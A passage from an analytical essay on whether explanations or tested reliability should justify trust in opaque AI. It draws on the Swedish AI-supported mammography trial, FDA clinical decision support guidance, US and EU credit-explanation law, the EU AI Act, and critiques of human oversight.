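| Indicator | What people would check |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the doses match known solutions and experimental data |
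| Robustness analysis | Whether a result comes from the core of the model or from a poor simplification in it |
| History of implementations | Where such programs have succeeded and failed |
| Expert knowledge | Whether cancer specialists judge the doses to be sound |

Durán and Jongsma think explanations cannot justify trust in an opaque model, because the software that produces them is opaque too. A doctor who sees a heat map has no more reason to believe the map than to believe the diagnosis. But hospitals can test an explanation by altering the input and running the model again, and the objection does not apply to models that people can read directly. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They present their theory as not requiring it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

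Afroogh and colleagues want scientific communities to test AI systems and certify their performance using shared protocols. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence that may come from understanding or familiarity, from reliance, which rests on consistent performance and verifiable outputs. They call the expert testing "verification", but a certificate is evidence about a system's general reliability, not about a particular decision, such as a refusal.

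Doctors have a further reason to prefer testing if explanations mislead them. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to bring the trust, transparency and protection against bias that people expect in decisions about individual patients, and that the methods' failures can cause problems for those decisions. They recommend rigorous validation instead, both where a model was developed and elsewhere.

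These critics do not reject explanations for every purpose. According to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute report on a talk by Ghassemi, people should use explanations to audit and monitor systems and catch their flaws. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits such criticisms and supports explainable AI.

### What the Swedish trial tested

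Breast cancer screening provides an unusually good test of the reliabilist position. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as is standard in Europe. In the other, an AI system called Transpara first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

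For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists first read the images without the marks, then turned the marks on. They always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found. The main result came later because it depended on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported that result. The table's interval cancer numbers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

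| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8 percent without it. Radiologists using AI found more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms, and did 44 percent fewer readings.

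Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The difference could easily be due to chance, so whether AI reduces interval cancers is still unknown. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if it led to at most 20 percent more interval cancers, and it met that standard.

The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent may overstate the benefit of using AI. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have made them easier to treat, but some might never have caused harm, and detecting those raises the percentage just as much. Reassuringly, the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not become more common.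 The trial did not compare deaths from breast cancer.

The procedure that passed the test included radiologists. At least one read every woman's images, and the marks showed them where to look. A mark is a simple explanation that a radiologist can check by examining the spot. No group received scores without marks, so the trial did not measure their effects separately. The trial is strong evidence that hospitals can benefit from a model whose computation nobody can follow, but weaker evidence that doctors can do without any explanation.

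### From an average to one image

A radiologist reading a mammogram cannot learn from a reliability figure of 80.5 percent whether that patient has cancer. Reliabilists can reply that a good system also reports how likely each answer is to be right. These confidence scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30 percent risk have the disease.

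Transpara's developers set its scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score, which means the scores are not probabilities. But *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same trial, reports how many cancers were found at each level of risk among 39,690 women who received a score. The third row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

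| Transpara's score | Examinations | Cancers found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10, without a special flag | 2,385 | 72 | 1 in 33 |
| 10, flagged as extra high risk | 490 | 136 | 1 in 3.6 |

A radiologist can learn much more from these frequencies than from the average. Even so, screening found no cancer in nearly three quarters of the flagged women. The radiologists had instructions to recall all flagged women except obvious false alarms, and they recalled 189 of the 490. Of those, 136 had cancer and 53 did not. Recalling all 490 would have produced 354 false alarms. The radiologists avoided 301 of them by looking at the images, which contained evidence about each woman that the flag did not.

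A low score does not prove that a woman is healthy either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) looked back at older mammograms and found that the version used in the Swedish trial had scored only 45 percent of interval cancers at 10 and the other 55 percent lower.

Calibration has limits. A model that gave every woman the same risk, equal to the average, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying who is at higher risk. A score can also be accurate on average for a group but wrong for part of it. Suppose half of the flagged women had scars from earlier surgery, and 10 percent of those with scars had cancer, compared with 46 percent of the rest. The average would still be 28 percent, but a radiologist who knew about a woman's surgery should not use that figure for her.

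The reliabilist can fairly answer that an explanation would not bring certainty either. Even if radiologists could follow every step of Transpara's computation, they would still need a biopsy to know whether a lump was cancer. A calibrated probability at least lets them weigh the harm of a missed cancer against that of a needless recall, as a bank weighs a default against lost interest. A false alarm in screening is also easier to correct than a mistaken loan refusal, because a recalled woman has further tests before anyone treats her, while a refused applicant normally gets no second test.

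### When patients, equipment or the model change

The Swedish trial used one screening program, one make of mammography machine, one AI system and 16 radiologists, most of them experienced. Even there, the system gave a score of 10 to only 7.2 percent of examinations, instead of the expected 10 percent or so.

Such a mismatch can matter more in breast cancer screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist to read the images, but it raised slightly more false alarms. When the researchers then ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care, the data differed enough from the earlier mammograms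 that they had to recalibrate its cutoff score. If a new scanner raises every score slightly and the cutoff stays the same, more healthy women will be sent for tests.

Vendors also update their software. In the comparison of Transpara's versions, the newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5 percent of the cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. It did no better on interval cancers. The newer version may well be an improvement, but a hospital that installs it is relying on a trial of the older one.

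The natural reply is to keep testing. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run updated models on them and compare the scores with known outcomes. This would quickly show how a new version rates old images, but not how radiologists would respond to its advice. Evidence from other countries is also growing. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI in Denmark's program. It also reports a rate of 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women. Neither was a randomized trial. England has begun a larger trial at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

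Monitoring works best when failures are common and quick to appear, but interval cancers are rare and slow to appear. At the Swedish rate without AI, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 18 interval cancers, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 10 to 26. The clinic would not notice a real increase of a fifth, or three to four cases, for years. It could see a change in recall rates or in the spread of scores much sooner, but these are only indirect signs of missed cancers.

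A good test result can also make people check a system's output less carefully. The Swedish radiologists rejected most of the software's strongest warnings. Lång and colleagues caution that if studies show AI to be safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much. After certification, they could then become less vigilant, even though the certified performance depended on their vigilance. Results from clinicians who received ratings from a deliberately biased model have already shown that such deference can reduce accuracy.

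Understanding how a model works can help people identify where its test record no longer predicts its performance, even if it does not help them check an individual answer. A developer who discovers that a classifier recognizes wolves by the snow behind them can predict that it will fail on summer photographs. A perfect record on winter photographs would not reveal this problem.

### The opacity of human experts

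Reliabilists often point out that doctors cannot fully explain their own judgments. London gives the example of a doctor deciding whether a drug will suit a patient who differs from those in the clinical trials. The doctor draws on associations that colleagues cannot inspect, and an equally qualified doctor might decide differently. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors operate MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and that patients still hold the doctors responsible for the results.

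The Swedish figures support part of this argument. Without AI, two radiologists read each woman's images and found only 73.8 percent of the cancers. Radiologists can practice without having to describe how they recognize a tumor. London also argues that researchers can measure and improve a model's accuracy more easily than a doctor's, since they can test the model on as many cases as they like.

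A radiologist can point to a spot and say what looks wrong with it, and a colleague can compare that reason with the image. Doctors' reasoning can still be unclear, but they must be licensed, and hospitals arrange second readings and hold meetings about difficult images. Requiring a model to pass similar checks does not hold it to a higher standard than people.

A second reading helps because two radiologists tend to overlook different things. If every hospital used the same model, they would all share its blind spots, and a second opinion from another hospital would not reveal them. But Lång and colleagues expect differences between AI systems to matter less than differences between radiologists, so a patient's result might depend less on who happened to be working that day.

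### Reasons for the person affected

Even if a bank's model had passed tests as thorough as the Swedish trial and correctly predicted that an applicant would default, the applicant could still reasonably ask why the bank had refused the loan. Without an answer, the applicant could not tell whether the bank had used a false record or a characteristic it had no right to consider, because a history of accurate predictions does not rule out either.

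Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability is not enough to justify acting on a result. They imagine an algorithm that correctly detects an increased risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors both want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Knowing that the algorithm is accurate doesn't settle which doctor is right. Durán and Jongsma think the parents or patient need to discuss the treatments and their risks and side effects, which a doctor can explain without explaining the algorithm. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with the fact that being justified in believing a result doesn't by itself justify acting on it.

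This answer suits patients better than loan applicants. A patient can turn down a treatment or ask for another, so it helps to hear about the options. An applicant who has been refused has no options to discuss and needs to know the reasons. The bank could give some of those reasons without explaining how the model works, by disclosing the records it used, the estimated risk and the cutoff. The applicant could then notice if someone else's missed payment had been recorded as theirs. But these facts would not show whether gender had influenced the estimate.

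How much explanation people are owed may also depend on how much the system can do on its own. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

A bank would also struggle to match the Swedish evidence of reliability. The researchers looked for later cancers among all the women in the trial, including those whom radiologists had cleared, but a bank sees repayment only from people it has lent to.

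## Laws that require people to be able to review automated advice

A loan officer about to refuse an application needs a way to check the software's advice, and the applicant needs enough information afterwards to challenge the refusal. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with these needs in separate rules. US medical-device law and parts of the EU's AI Act concern the person making the decision, while US credit law and EU data-protection law mainly give rights to the person affected.

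### When US law exempts medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions and supplies the examples in this table.

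| Criterion | What the software must do | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from medical equipment | A program that looks for abnormal structures in a scan |
| 2 | Use medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines | A program that bases a diagnosis on information from no accepted source |
| 3 | Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | A program that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take |
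| 4 | Enable that professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them | A program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |

Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt. Hospitals may still be able to use software that fails one, but it is a medical device, and the FDA can require its maker to get clearance or approval first. A company whose model no doctor can check can therefore submit evidence, including clinical trials, to the FDA instead. Software that reads mammograms always fails Criterion 1, however good its explanations are.

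### What a doctor must be able to review

To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed the algorithm, and how it performed in validation studies. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Companies may take another approach if it also lets doctors review the basis of the recommendations. Most of this information concerns the software's general reliability, and only the facts about the patient can help a doctor check a particular recommendation.

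In one example from the FDA's guidance, a program ranks cancer drugs for a patient using a database of clinical studies. The program can meet Criterion 4 because the doctor gets the full study reports and learns which studies most closely match the patient. The doctor can then read those studies and judge whether they support the top-ranked drug.

The other program suggests what to do after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It fails because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the training and validation data, and does not tell the doctor which key variables influenced the recommendation.

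The maker of the mammogram program could try to fix the last problem by adding feature scores. The doctor would then know more about the basis of the recommendation, but these scores seldom show whether a recommendation is right. Reviewing the basis of a recommendation is therefore a weaker requirement than verifying the recommendation.

The FDA does not routinely ask for evidence that doctors can do either, though it says developers may sometimes need to test usability. At a public briefing in March, published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA official Aneesh Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations on what testing would show that software meets Criterion 4, but might ask for test results if it had doubts. Software could therefore qualify even if its developer never tested how often doctors reject wrong recommendations.

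### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version on January 29 with a minor correction. The statutory criteria did not change. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They find it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment.

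The table compares the two versions. Its 2022 column is based on Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) and JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
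| Time-critical decisions | Software for them fails Criterion 3 | Software for them fails Criterion 4 |
| Level of automation | Considered under Criterion 3 | Considered under Criterion 4 |

In 2022, according to JD Supra, the FDA thought people might be more likely to over-rely on software that gave one answer instead of a list. Under the new policy, a program may recommend one antibiotic, or give a single score for a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, if that is the only clinically appropriate output. Such a program is still legally a device, so the FDA could enforce the rules later.

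The FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate, as National Law Review points out. If a program wrongly rules out a second antibiotic, the doctor sees one recommendation and no sign that there was a choice, whereas a list would have shown the alternative.

The FDA moved time-critical decisions to Criterion 4, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A program that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm therefore remains a medical device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the meaning of "time-critical" is still unclear. In March, Deoras said that some recommendations about harm within 24 hours might still meet the criterion, which did not settle the question.

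The FDA also argues that urgency increases automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticizes the agency for citing little evidence of this bias. The experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate supports the general concern, but it did not compare urgent decisions with non-urgent ones.

According to Deoras, software built on a large language model can also meet Criterion 4 if it lets doctors review the basis of its recommendations. A model that links each recommendation to the guideline it comes from might qualify. A model that offers only a well-written argument gives the doctor much less to check.

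### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, or tell them that they can ask for these. Under the regulation, as quoted in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* from America's Credit Unions, it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

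The official commentary on this duty, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. In effect, the law requires the reasons to be faithful, whether or not they are plausible. If a model penalizes old cars, the lender must give "age of automobile" as a reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

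However, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted. A notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Applicants therefore learn which facts to check, but not how much each one mattered or what change would have led to approval.

Lenders can also choose how to select the reasons. Under the commentary, they can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who just passed or with the average for all applicants, and the two comparisons can give different reasons. The table shows both comparisons for the applicant with a 50 percent risk on the small credit scorecard, using invented averages and assuming the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 40 percent. A positive difference means the factor made this applicant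 riskier than the comparison group.

| Factor | This applicant | Just approved | Difference in points | All applicants | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 1.2 | +0.64 | 1.5 | +0.40 |
| Debt as a share of yearly income | 50% | 60% | −0.30 | 20% | +0.90 |
| Years in the job | 1 | 2 | +0.10 | 3 | +0.20 |

The applicant's main problem is missed payments, and debt is not a reason at all, if the lender compares the applicant with people who just passed. Debt becomes the main reason if the comparison is with all applicants. If a model used 20 factors, the lender's choice of method could determine whether missed payments appeared among the four reasons, and so whether the applicant had any cause to notice that one of the missed payments was someone else's.

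The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the applicant a better chance of finding that mistake. It requires a lender to disclose that it used a credit report, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew two guidance documents on lenders' use of complex models (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The first warned that post-hoc explanations only "approximate models" and that lenders still had to be able to validate them (CFPB, 2022). The second said lenders could not pick reasons from the CFPB's sample checklist if those reasons did not accurately describe why they had refused credit (CFPB, 2023).

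The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, including the end of the "effects test" for practices that disadvantage a group without mentioning it, but none concerns refusal notices. A lender that uses an opaque model must still give accurate reasons, but it has less official advice on how to obtain them.

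### Two European rulings on credit scores

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

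A bank could try to avoid these rules by having an employee sign each refusal. The Court of Justice of the EU limited this option in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and, in general terms, how it calculated scores. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

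The court held that SCHUFA's production of the credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman would have had to ask the bank for information that only SCHUFA had.

The court explained what this information must include in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer could not afford it. An Austrian court had already ruled that the agency owed the customer meaningful information, and the dispute was over how much.

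The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that telling people the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data-protection authority or a competent court, which decides how much the person may see.

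The court linked this right to the person's ability to contest the decision. A counterfactual can help a person do so, but it helps a customer find a false record only if the company happens to choose one that mentions that record.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for people who use a system and people affected by it. Under Article 13, companies must design high-risk systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups.

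Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. But a warning can make people aware of this bias without making them better at noticing wrong advice, and the article does not require companies to show that overseers catch the system's mistakes.

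The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Checking is more realistic here than in lending, because the reviewers can compare the two images, while a loan officer has nothing similar to check a forecast of default against.

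Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has a significant adverse effect on them. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that an employee makes with the system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

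Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them. According to National Law Review, the duties for uses such as credit assessment now start on December 2, 2027, while products such as medical devices have a separate timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI in such products.

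| Provision | Credit scoring | AI in a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 86 | Apparently August 2, 2026, but perhaps without effect until December 2, 2027 | Does not apply |

Article 86 seems to have kept its original date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering the bulk of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, a person can use Article 86 only against a decision based on a high-risk system, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III. A bank could therefore argue that its scoring model does not count as high-risk until December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

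### One refused loan and one recommended antibiotic

Suppose a bank relies heavily on an outside agency's credit score and refuses an applicant because a stranger's missed payment lowered the score. In the US, the refusal notice would probably list missed payments as a reason, and the applicant could find the mistaken entry in their credit report. None of the US credit rules described above gives the loan officer a way to check the score before refusing.

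In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling would let the applicant demand an explanation from the agency. A consumer credit directive, which EU countries were due to apply from November 20, 2026, also gives borrowers the right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. From December 2027, the officer should have instructions for interpreting the score and the ability to override it. These rules could help someone find the false record. If the records were correct, neither the officer nor the applicant could use the rules to find out whether the applicant would have repaid.

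A program might recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The US FDA would not intend to enforce its medical device rules if this were the only appropriate drug, the decision were not urgent and the doctor could review the basis of the recommendation. If the screen showed the relevant guideline and the patient's details, the doctor could check whether the recommendation follows from them. That would not prove that the drug will work, but it is a much better check than the loan officer has.

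The exemption gives the patient no right to an explanation. In the EU, the same program would normally be a medical device. If it counted as high-risk, Articles 13 and 14 would help the doctor from August 2028. The patient could not use Article 86, because it covers listed uses such as credit scoring and emergency triage but not ordinary treatment advice. The patient would have to ask the doctor, who has a separate duty to discuss the treatment and its risks.

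### Ben Green's objection to oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes from the research that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies depend on. Some of the policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that staff be free to overrule the software, and others try to make oversight meaningful, for instance by requiring that staff understand the system.

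He also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An agency may adopt a flawed algorithm that it would otherwise have rejected, because it expects its staff to catch the errors. When they miss one, they may be blamed instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that sold it.

People can sometimes improve on a model's advice, so Green's conclusion about ability is too broad if it means they never can. People who were better than the model at a task gained from working with it, and the Swedish radiologists correctly dismissed most of the software's strongest warnings. But those radiologists followed a procedure that researchers had tested in a trial, and most organizations that rely on human oversight have no such evidence for theirs.

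Defenders of oversight can reply that it is also needed to make someone responsible for a decision. Unlike a program, a doctor can lose a license for prescribing the wrong drug. This is a good reason to name a responsible person, but naming one does not enable that person to find mistakes. It would be unfair to blame a loan officer for following a wrong score if the officer had only two minutes per application and could not see the payment records. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring organizations to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. The bank would still be responsible for the officer's working conditions.

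The reply about contesting decisions is stronger, because reviewing a complaint is easier than supervising a model. The applicant can bring new evidence, such as a bank statement showing that the missed payment was someone else's, so the reviewer does not have to detect the error from a score and an explanation alone. Experiments on explanations rarely test this, since participants usually see only the case, the advice and the explanation. However, the right to contest protects only people who complain, and it works better for false records than for doubtful forecasts.

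Green's proposal does not require giving up either benefit. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the system. A bank could produce such evidence by adding test applications with known errors, such as a missed payment that belongs to another customer, to its officers' normal work and counting how many errors they catch. None of the laws described here expressly requires such a test.
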